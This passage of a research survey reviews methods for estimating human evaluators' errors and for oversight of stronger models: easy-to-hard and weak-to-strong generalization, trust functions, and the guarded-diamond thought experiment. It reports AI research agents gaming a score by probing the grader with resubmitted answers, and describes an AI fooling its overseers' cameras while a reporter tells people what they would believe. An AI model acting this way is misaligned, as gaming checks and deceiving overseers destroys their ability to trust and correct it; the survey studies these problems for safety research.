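Some cases cannot be checked when people judge them but can be checked a year later. They make good tests because, at the time of judging, nobody can look up the right answer or choose a model that fits it.

Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, using research problems that people solved after the agent's knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data end. More of these problems would be available for weaker models with earlier cut-offs. They also suggest using tasks that experts can check easily but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching.

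People have no training cut-off date, so researchers would have to collect human evaluators' verdicts before the answers are known. They could, for instance, ask referees to judge results from OpenAI's October release that had no complete Lean certificate, publish a predicted error rate for them, and wait for certificates or counterexamples. If an AI model helped the referees, its training data would also have to predate the answers.

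This method has a weakness: the cases that become checkable are not a random sample. People and AI systems will probably formalise the more tractable proofs first, and a false claim never receives a certificate, although someone may refute it. An error model could therefore do well on cases resolved within a year and badly on those that remain open. A safety argument that relies on concepts no human can follow may never be resolved.

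### How far anyone has tested this on people

No published study appears to have fitted a model to human evaluators' errors on easy cases and then used it to predict their errors on harder ones, though a few have come close.

Chess has the best reference answers. Computers have solved every position with a small number of pieces and stored the outcomes under perfect play in tables. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used the tables for positions with up to six pieces to find blunders, which are moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by top tournament players.

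They compared three kinds of information for predicting a blunder: the player's skill, the time available, and the difficulty of the position. Difficulty was by far the most useful, which is encouraging for error models because they rely on features of the case. But their basic measures of difficulty were the number of legal moves and the number of those that were blunders. Counting the blunders requires the table, so nobody could calculate difficulty this way for a case that humans cannot check.

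Chess would still suit the missing test. Researchers could fit a model to human errors in positions with up to six pieces, using only features that a person can see on the board. They could then predict the errors in seven-piece positions and look up the answers in tables that already existed in 2016. Choosing a move differs from judging someone else's proof, but the test would at least involve real people and perfect reference answers.

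Nuclear safety researchers have tested advance predictions of human error, though in operating a reactor rather than in evaluation. In *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, Forester, Dang and colleagues describe a study of 14 licensed crews in a Norwegian simulator. Each crew faced an easier and a harder version of two accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of feedwater. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at each of 13 required actions, what would cause the difficulty, and how events would unfold. The researchers ranked the actions by how much difficulty the crews had with them, then compared that ranking with the predictions.

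Fourteen crews are too few to measure small error rates. If none of them fails at an action, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. The researchers therefore also considered near misses and other visible problems when they ranked the actions.

The predictions varied in accuracy. One method with a reputation for caution was too optimistic about some actions, and another did not always identify when error rates would be very high or very low. Some teams described the crews' problems well but did not turn the descriptions into suitable probabilities. One team's probabilities were mostly a poor match for the tube accident, but after it used those results to adjust its analysis, its predictions for the feedwater accident were very close. This result comes from only one team, but it suggests that feedback on one task can improve predictions for another when the same people perform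 both.

Taylor (2014), in *Improving Scenario Analysis for HRA*, attributes part of the variation between the teams' predictions to weak scenario analysis. Analysts found it hard to foresee how an accident would develop and where operators would run into trouble. This problem will be worse in cases that humans cannot check, because it is hard to predict where readers will go wrong in an argument that nobody fully understands.

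*Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) describes models that predict the errors of people who rate search results on a five-point scale. These raters are the closest match to evaluators. Subject matter experts audited some of the ratings and could overturn them, and the researchers used only audited tasks. Many of the models' inputs were error rates over the previous 7 to 28 days, either for the individual annotator or for everyone on the same task. Such a model needs new audits regularly, and experts can't provide them once they can no longer tell who is right.

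### Training AI models on easy cases

There is much more evidence about AI models. Easy-to-hard generalization is good performance on hard cases by a model trained only on easier, reliably labelled ones. Experiments on it resemble the test above because researchers withhold the answers to the hard cases and use them only for scoring.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported an optimistic early result, mainly with Llama 2, a model that is now long obsolete. They used four sets of questions, on school science, high school and college science, general knowledge and school mathematics. Their measures of difficulty included school grade, experts' ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They then compared the model's accuracy on hard questions after it had seen easy examples with answers, hard examples with answers,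 or no examples, and calculated

share of gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

If the model gets 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples have recovered 80% of the gap. These are the results when the researchers put eight or ten examples in the prompt:

| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Share recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grade | 96% | 86% to 106% |
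| School science | Expert rating | 98% | 62% to 134% |
| School science | Type of thinking required | 100% | 80% to 120% |
| High school and college science | School level | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| General knowledge | Reasoning steps | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| School mathematics | Reasoning steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

The estimates all lie between 70% and 100%, but several intervals are very wide. When the hard examples improve accuracy by only a few points, a small error in any of the three accuracies changes the ratio a lot. The result is solid for school science by grade and much weaker for general knowledge.

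Hase and colleagues also tested a larger difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions. On college science questions, 8th grade examples recovered 74% of the performance gap and 3rd grade examples recovered 57%. They think easy examples work because the model already learned the relevant knowledge in its original training, and the examples prompt it to use that knowledge. They could not rule out that the model had memorised some of the test questions, so they recommend testing with private or newer ones. They also warn that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can reliably label, such as unsolved scientific ones.

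In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguished between models that answer questions and models that evaluate answers. They used competition mathematics problems with official difficulty levels, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained both kinds on easy problems only, then used the evaluators to score many attempted solutions to each problem, including the hard ones.

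Sun and colleagues' largest answering model solved 52.5% of 500 problems of all levels when it produced 1,024 solutions to each and an evaluator's scores weighted the vote. Plain majority voting among 256 solutions reached at most 46.0% with answering models trained on easy problems. The evaluator's advantage was larger on the harder problems, and they conclude that evaluators generalize from easy problems to hard ones better than answering models do. They found a similar benefit in programming, where choosing the best of 16 programs rather than taking one raised the larger model's score from 3.3% to 10.7% on interview-level problems and from 0% to 3% on competition problems, although 3% was only three problems.

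They also used the evaluators to provide rewards for further training. A smaller model trained this way scored 34.0%, above the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all levels. Most of its improvement came from the easy problems, where its score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard problems, its score rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. With another set of training data, the gain on hard problems was 2.7 points.

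The best evaluators in Sun and colleagues' study judged solutions step by step, which may explain why they still worked on harder problems. A hard solution can consist largely of steps that would look familiar in an easy one. If that holds for human readers too, a model that predicts their errors on single steps might extend to hard problems better than one that predicts their errors on whole proofs. But Sun and colleagues judged their evaluators mainly by whether the scores led to better final answers. They did not focus on how often an evaluator accepted a wrong solution at each difficulty level, which we would need to know to compare its errors with human errors.

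### When difficulty means difficulty for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different measure of difficulty. They estimated difficulty from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 AI models on each of six sets of questions, without using human opinion. They fitted an item response model with the AI models as the students, so a question counted as hard if even capable models tended to fail it. They then sorted each set into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

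Training helped most on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training group, and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On one broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring groups but much worse from about the middle of the difficulty scale. When the difference was large, trained models sometimes did worse than they had before training. The pattern was similar for seven models of different sizes, but it varied between sets of questions. On school science questions, training on any one group made almost no difference to performance on the others.

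The difficulty of a question for models was generally only weakly related to the usual human measures, such as school grade or question length. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, but in a broad set of exam questions, longer answers went with questions that were easier for models (−0.28). A group of questions that is hard for models may therefore contain some that people find easy. Hase and colleagues' hard questions may likewise have included many that were easy for the model, which would make the gap it crossed look wider than it was.

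This comparison doesn't show which questions are hard for people, because school grade and question length are only guesses about human difficulty. The South Korean exam data include the share of students who failed each question. That share correlated with the models' accuracy at about −0.5, so the questions that are hard for people and those that are hard for models overlap to some extent.

The two teams also used different baselines. Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared it with no further training. The models Kordi and colleagues used had already been trained to follow instructions, so there may have been less ability left for further training to bring out. A small gain on the hardest group could therefore mean that training on easy examples doesn't carry over, or that further training of any kind would not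 have helped much. Training on groups closer in difficulty gave better results, which favours the first explanation for at least some sets of questions. Faulty reference answers could also explain a small gain if they are concentrated in the hardest groups, as Guo found with images, because a model would get no credit for learning to answer those questions correctly.

### Salient features, lopsided labels and unanswerable questions

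Ordinary benchmarks may also overstate how well these methods work. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for easy-to-hard training and for unsupervised elicitation, which tries to get a model to report what is true without using any labels. They trained their easy-to-hard method to recognise truth in the model's internal activity, using simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to quite different tasks.

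Their first challenge was a feature that stands out more than the truth. The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the researchers added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution instead, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2. In another test, on whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

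The professor's remark would probably mislead many human evaluators too. If experts are usually right on easy cases, a method can learn to follow their opinions and show no sign of it until the experts are wrong.

The second challenge was imbalanced training data, which is common in safety work because most of what an AI model does is harmless. The methods had to rank sequences of computer commands by how suspicious they were. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen malicious sequence above a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing scores 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training does not use those examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

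For the third challenge, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political claims that have no objectively right answer. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores near the middle. They measured this with

relative confidence = ½ Var(*G*) / Var(*X*),

where *G* is the set of scores on the mathematics and *X* is an equal mixture of both sets. The result is 50% if the scores have the same distribution in both sets, and close to 100% if the political claims all get scores near the average for the mathematics. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some were good at telling right from wrong solutions. In their summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, mention a method that ended up classifying all politically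 liberal answers as correct.

Combining several methods helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests are artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics, which a method can separate by topic alone. They are most concerned that, on a task people can't mark, a method that relies on the wrong feature would produce confident answers and nobody would notice until something went badly wrong.

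### From AI skill to human error

These experiments test whether an AI model's skill carries over to harder cases when its training labels are clean or when it has no labels. Sun and colleagues explicitly assume that human supervision on easy problems is of high quality, and training on flawed labels is a separate problem. None of the experiments measures whether people's mistakes keep the same pattern as cases get harder, and the answer to that question could be different. A model may solve hard problems because it learned the necessary mathematics from its original training data, which has no bearing on whether a tired referee will overlook a missing condition.

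One way to connect the two is to use a model trained on easy cases as a source of reference answers for hard ones. Suppose the model is wrong on a share *c* of yes-or-no cases and disagrees with the evaluators on a share *d*. It follows from the earlier formula for disagreements that the evaluators' error rate *q* must satisfy

*d* − *c* ≤ *q* ≤ *d* + *c*,

depending on how many of the model's mistakes the evaluators share. With *c* = 10% and *d* = 34%, the evaluators are wrong on between 24% and 44% of cases. A more accurate model gives a narrower range. But researchers can measure *c* only on checkable cases, so on uncheckable ones they would have to assume that the model's skill carries over.

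The other way is to train an AI model to predict the human errors directly. Researchers would need a set of cases that covers a wide range of difficulty, with a trusted reference answer and several quick judgements for each case. One group of people would provide the judgements and another would establish how hard each case is for humans. The researchers would train the model on the first group's errors on the easy cases and have it predict that group's errors on the hard ones.

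Researchers could score the error model with Hase and colleagues' formula, comparing it with a model trained on errors at the hard levels and with a simple forecast that the error rate stays the same. They could also borrow from Canavan and colleagues by adding an expert's opinion to some of the cases and making it wrong more often at the hard levels. An error model might predict the resulting rise in errors if it had learned why people err, but would miss it if it had learned only how often they do.

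## Testing with weak supervisors and strong models

The easy-to-hard experiments relied on correct labels, but human evaluators also produce wrong ones, and an AI model trained on them may copy the mistakes. Researchers cannot measure this copying on cases that humans cannot check, but they can run an experiment that substitutes a small AI model for the human. The small model labels a set of cases imperfectly, and a much more capable model learns from those labels. The researchers keep the correct answers out of the training data and use them to see which of the small model's mistakes the capable model repeats.

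Weak-to-strong generalization is when the student does better than its supervisor. It would also help find human errors. A student that does not repeat its supervisor's mistakes will disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, so its disagreements with people could point to errors that no person would find. Comparing their answers would not reveal any mistakes the student has copied.

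### The original experiment

The design comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who worked at OpenAI with models from the now-obsolete GPT-4 family. The largest model had used about ten million times as much computation in its original training as the smallest. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new cases, and trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, and called its accuracy the ceiling. They then calculated

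performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one experiment, an old image classifier labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger vision model scored 60.7% after training on those labels and 63.7% after training on correct ones, so it recovered

(60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) ≈ 58%

of the gap. An even stronger vision model scored 64.2% but recovered only 42%, because its ceiling was 74.9%.

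The main experiments covered three kinds of task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

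A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. This task is the closest to how developers use human feedback, and it had the worst results. The labels treated as correct were human preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to match people's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The same reward made smaller students slightly worse, and none of the team's methods worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

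### Counting the copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues measured copying by recording how often the student gave the same answer as its supervisor. With ordinary training, the two often agreed on noticeably more cases than the supervisor got right, so they must have shared some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling and 15 more on language questions, but finding that moment requires knowing the right answers.

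A rough calculation seems to show that copying explains most of the student's errors. Approximate values from the plots for language questions suggest a supervisor that is right 60% of the time, and a medium-sized student that agrees with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student is then wrong on

10% × 60% = 6% of questions where the supervisor is right, and

70% × 40% = 28% of questions where the supervisor is wrong.

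The paper does not show that 28 of the student's 34 points of error are copied from the supervisor. Some questions are hard for both models, and two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong always give the same answer. To separate copying from shared difficulty, we would need to know how often the ceiling model also fails on the questions the supervisor got wrong, which the agreement plots do not show.

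We can still estimate a range for how much error the weak labels cause. On some of the language tasks, models trained on correct labels averaged 82% accuracy, so suppose the ceiling model is wrong on 18% of questions. If its errors were spread evenly, about 7 points of them would fall where the supervisor is wrong, leaving 21 of the 28 points due to the weak labels. If all 18 points fell there, the weak labels would explain only 10. This estimate is rough because the inputs come from different mixtures of tasks and model sizes, but it suggests that copying causes a lot of the error, though well under 28 points.

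Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes, even though training rewarded agreement and larger models have more capacity to imitate. This is encouraging, but the same ambiguity applies, because a larger student makes fewer mistakes of its own and so would share fewer with its supervisor by chance, even if it copied just as many.

### Same error rate, different lessons

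Burns and colleagues also made artificial labels that were wrong exactly as often as a real supervisor's, but on different questions. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were on randomly chosen questions, but quickly learned the errors when they were on the longest questions. The share of the gap recovered varied widely despite the identical error rate.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the supervisor's answer, so the student could match the supervisor's labels just by repeating it. Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2%. Rewarding confidence raised recovery to only 4.6%, compared with around 80% on the original questions.

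An evaluator's error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a student model will learn from the evaluator. Training on many labels works like taking a majority vote. Suppose that evaluators wrongly accept 30% of proofs with a certain flaw, more or less at random. Most labels for these proofs are still right, so a student with enough examples can learn to reject proofs with that flaw. If evaluators accept 70% of them, a student that fits the labels well will learn to accept them too.

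### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a relationship between a student's improvement and its disagreement with its supervisor. Let *f* be the true answers, *w* the supervisor's labels and *s* the student's answers, all as numerical scores. Let *D* be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. Then, under certain conditions,

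*D*(*s*, *f*) ≤ *D*(*w*, *f*) − *D*(*s*, *w*).

The last term is the misfit, the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor after training. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least this amount.

The proof assumes that the student finds the rule closest to the supervisor's labels among all the rules it can learn, and that the true rule is one of these. It also assumes that the set of rules is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two rules in the set is also in the set.

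Picture the rules as points in a region, with the supervisor's labels at a point outside it. The student is at the nearest point in the region, and the truth is somewhere else in the region. Because the region is convex, the student could move in a straight line towards the truth. If the angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth were less than 90 degrees, a small step along that line would bring the student closer to the supervisor, but it is already as close as possible. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances:

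*D*(*w*, *f*) ≥ *D*(*s*, *f*) + *D*(*s*, *w*).

The supervisor's error is therefore at least as large as the misfit. If the supervisor is a person, this gives a lower limit on human error without requiring reference answers. However, the limit depends on the truth being among the rules the student can learn, which nobody can confirm on uncheckable cases. The limit also misses every error that the student copies, so a misfit of zero could occur with either a perfect supervisor or a terrible one. Frequent disagreement doesn't by itself show that the student is more accurate, since a student that ignored its labels would also disagree with them often.

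*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) later extended the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) dropped the requirements for a convex set and a student that can learn the truth. But its guaranteed improvement is the misfit minus a correction *ε*, and it holds on average over many training runs instead of for each one. The formula for *ε* includes the distance between the student's answers and the truth, so researchers generally can't calculate it where the truth is unknown.

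### Which errors survive

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe what happens to each part of a supervisor's error. In the simplest case they study, the student inherits any part that fits a pattern it can represent and filters out the rest. If *A* is the error the student would have after training on perfect labels, then

student's error = *A* + inherited error,

student's improvement over the supervisor = filtered error − *A*.

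Suppose that a supervisor's squared error of 5 has two parts, 4 and 1, and that *A* is 0. The student's error is 1 if it filters out the larger part and 4 if it filters out the smaller part. In Li and Cai's own example, two sets of supervisors both have an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

This fits the experiments with artificial labels. The student can filter out random mistakes because they follow no pattern, but it easily learns a consistent error such as being wrong on long questions. Occasional human slips should therefore do less lasting damage than a habit of trusting any claim with a citation. Li and Cai's formulas are exact only for squared error and for students whose answers depend linearly on their labels, so they are a guide to what might happen with large language models.

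Li and Cai also prove that it is impossible to tell from unlabelled data how much error a student has inherited. Like Afrin and Shihab, they compare two worlds that differ only in the true answers. In one world, the student's squared error is 1 unit higher than its supervisor's, and in the other it is 3 units lower. A modest number of correct labels can be enough to determine which supervisors to use. When there are few supervisors, the number needed can be small even if the student is very complex, but uncheckable cases have no correct labels.

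*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies linear models in which a student can beat a teacher of equal capacity, but often only within a limited range of training set sizes. With too few of the teacher's labels, the student learns too little, and with too many it reproduces the teacher's errors. The paper points to experiments with language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually erased the student's advantage. Collecting more human judgements of the same kind could therefore make a model worse.

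Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested 12 supervisor-student pairs of language models on 15 tasks. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, as one would expect if they benefit from combining their own knowledge with the supervisor's. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If this pattern holds, a student and an AI supervisor may increasingly share errors that training cannot filter out.

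### When unusual cases become more common

Cows usually appear in photographs of pastures and camels in photographs of deserts, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background. It will then fail on the occasional cow in a desert. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) uses this example to explain what happens when a supervisor has learned from data with few unusual cases.

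In the mathematical model, the supervisor confuses the animal with its background more than the student does. The student's advantage depends on the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data and in the data the supervisor labels for the student. If the shares are equal, the student always surpasses the supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student's advantage tends to shrink as the squared difference between them grows, and it can disappear even with unlimited labels. Experiments on image classification supported the theory.

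Human evaluators learned to find mistakes mainly in human-written work, but the cases they cannot check may contain a much larger share of mistakes that no human would make. We cannot tell from a successful weak-to-strong experiment on familiar cases how much of its success would remain when the mistakes are different.

Liu and colleagues propose retraining the student on the cases where it is most confident. This improved results across ten pairs of models and doesn't require anyone to identify the unusual cases. But it relies on the student's confident answers usually being correct, which would be hard to confirm on cases that humans cannot check.

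### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to remove the supervisor's wrong labels before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train a small neural network that uses the supervisor's internal activity while producing a label to estimate whether the label is correct. They fit this error model, called a trust function, on a dataset with known answers, then apply it to a different dataset and train the student only on the labels it scores highest.

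The method nearly matched training on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success from the student's accuracy before any training, while the performance gap recovered starts from the supervisor's accuracy. The choice makes a large difference. In one experiment on general knowledge, a supervisor with one billion parameters scored 43.1% and taught a student with 13 billion:

| Student's training | Accuracy | Share of possible improvement | Performance gap recovered |
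|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| Most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |

By the usual measure, the student had recovered 81% of the gap before training on any labels, so a high score can mean that the student could already answer the questions. The measure can also hide cases where training made the student worse. Burns and colleagues found that some large models solved fewer chess puzzles after learning from a much weaker supervisor than they did with no further training.

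The mathematics experiments come closest to the test we need for human error models. The researchers trained a trust function on one set of competition problems and applied it to labels for a harder, olympiad-level set. Given a random right label and a random wrong one, it rated the right one higher 83% of the time. Even so, 31% of the labels it kept were wrong. One student scored 26.0% when trained on unfiltered labels, 26.6% on the filtered labels and 27.4% on correct labels. The trust function still worked on harder problems, but it added little to what training on flawed labels had already achieved.

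Trust functions transferred well between datasets with the same format, but became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. They also need access to the supervisor's internal activity, which is not available for human supervisors. A human version would have to use cruder signals, such as how long someone took to decide.

Simple filtering to remove bad labels can also lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave student models weak on hard ones, according to *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025). This is a particular problem for cases that humans cannot check, because the questions people judge least reliably are probably the ones on which a model most needs training.

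### When AI agents optimise the score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on this problem, using a set of questions about which chatbot response is better. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

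The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in coding.

Another of the agents' methods used an error model to estimate how likely the supervisor was to be wrong about each case, based on features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the strong model agreed. The method then corrected the labels, and it recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiment. When Wen and colleagues tried it on the larger Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that their way of extracting the strong model's own opinions was too simple.

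The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each question, which was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from the change in their score. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

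All of this progress depended on a score that the researchers calculated from correct answers. Developers would have no such score to optimise on uncheckable cases, so they would have to choose a method using checkable cases and assume that it transfers. The results in coding and at production scale show that this assumption can be risky.

### Are a small model's errors like human errors?

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their experiment may be too optimistic about human supervision. The more serious is that human errors may be easier to copy than small models' errors. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are good at predicting what people will think and say, but they have no comparable practice at predicting small models' mistakes. A student trained on human labels may therefore be more likely to become a human simulator, which reports what a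 human would conclude instead of what it has worked out. The test that gave the student the supervisor's answer shows how badly weak-to-strong training can fail when errors are easy to copy.

For the same reason, the trend towards less copying in larger students might reverse. A larger model is better at answering questions correctly, but it is probably also better at predicting human mistakes. Experiments with small models as supervisors can't show which improvement would matter more.

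The other problem is that the students may already have seen people answer similar questions in their original training data. Knowledge beyond what any human has written might be harder to draw out. The image experiment avoided this problem because the strong vision models had never seen labels before. They still recovered 58% and 42% of the gap, but on recognising objects in photographs, a task well within human ability.

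A small model's errors also have different causes. It fails mainly because it lacks ability, whereas a capable person can fail through tiredness or confirmation bias. Researchers could measure how far the resulting mistakes overlap. Goel and colleagues describe an existing measure, first developed to compare image classifiers with people:

*k* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

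Here two judges "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. If a person and a small model are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they should agree on 68% of cases, like the judges in the latent-class example. If they agree on 84%, *k* is 0.5, halfway between independent errors and complete overlap. A small model with a high *k* would be a better stand-in for a person, at least on the kind of cases tested. Even then, a student might learn the same mistakes more easily from one judge's labels than from the other's, if the mistakes go with different patterns in each judge's remaining labels.

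Burns and colleagues suggest a more direct check, such as having third-grade children supervise a strong model. Researchers could also use adults' quick judgements of mathematical claims that Lean has proved or refuted. They would train one student model on the human labels and another on labels with the same number of errors placed at random. If the first model did much worse, the cause would be the pattern of the human errors, not their number, and the model's mistakes would show which errors it had copied. Repeating the experiment at several difficulty levels would show whether copying increases as the claims get harder for people to judge.

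## Why success on every checkable case can still mislead

Suppose an AI model trained on human verdicts gives the right answer in every case that people can check. It may have learned to report what is true, or it may be a human simulator, which reports what people would conclude. Both give the same answers wherever people are right, so comparing answers on checkable cases can't tell them apart. Any fitted model can have a similar problem, since two curves can agree on all the data and diverge beyond them. Here there is also a specific reason to worry about the human simulator, because the training labels record what people concluded.

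Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) used the example of a guarded diamond to develop this argument in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

### The guarded diamond

An AI system protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a plan for operating the machinery and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they rate highly. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. If a plan swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture, the video can look perfect even though the diamond is gone. More cameras would make tampering harder, but a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool all of them.

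The predictor can forecast such a video only if its internal activity somehow represents the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore suppose that developers add a "reporter", which reads this activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The developers train the reporter on plans simple enough that people can be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly about complicated ones.

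At least two kinds of reporter fit this training data perfectly. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks up the diamond's location and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from only the plan and the predicted video.

| Plan | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
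|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no tampering | In the vault | "In the vault" | "In the vault" |
| Simple, obvious tampering | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Complicated, no tampering | In the vault | "In the vault" | "In the vault" |
| Complicated, hidden tampering | Gone | "Gone" | "In the vault" |

The training data cover only the first two rows, and the reporters differ only in the last.

Christiano and colleagues give a reason why training might produce a reporter that is a human simulator, though they do not claim to know which reporter it would produce. They imagine people living in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. These people see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid, and they explain what they see with a short list of objects that move in familiar ways. A direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up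 each object, while a human simulator needs only the list and the rules people use. If the patterns are large enough, the simulator could be both simpler and faster than the translator, and training that favours simple or fast solutions would then favour the simulator.

### Better labels, better simulators

Including cases that ordinary observers get wrong, with correct labels from someone better informed, rules out a simulator of ordinary observers. But a simulator of the better-informed person still fits all the labels. Christiano and colleagues consider increasingly ambitious ways to add such cases, and each has the same problem.

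Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the results. The camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer contradicts the label. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses, gets the label right. It fails only when the AI system uses a weakness that no person would have thought of, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory through a physical effect in transistors that people don't understand.

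AI assistants could teach people about that effect and much other new science. The operator could then exploit the effect and label the result correctly, which would rule out a reporter that simulates someone without this knowledge. But the predictor may have learned things that no feasible amount of research would teach people. Christiano and colleagues compare an AI model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why they fold that way. The second model might take far more computing power to train. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people the developers can produce would fit every label but still miss tampering that relies on what those people don't know.

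People might skip the research and have a computer search for the change to their picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, just as a list of particle positions has no entry for "diamond". People who adopted it could predict the video but might not know how to answer the question about the diamond.

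### What corrections teach

The same ambiguity affects any attempt to learn human errors from careful deliberation. Suppose researchers train an error model on quick verdicts that a careful panel has upheld or overturned. The model could learn the probability that a quick verdict is wrong, or the probability that the panel would overturn it. These probabilities are equal wherever the panel is right, so success on those cases does not show which one the model has learned.

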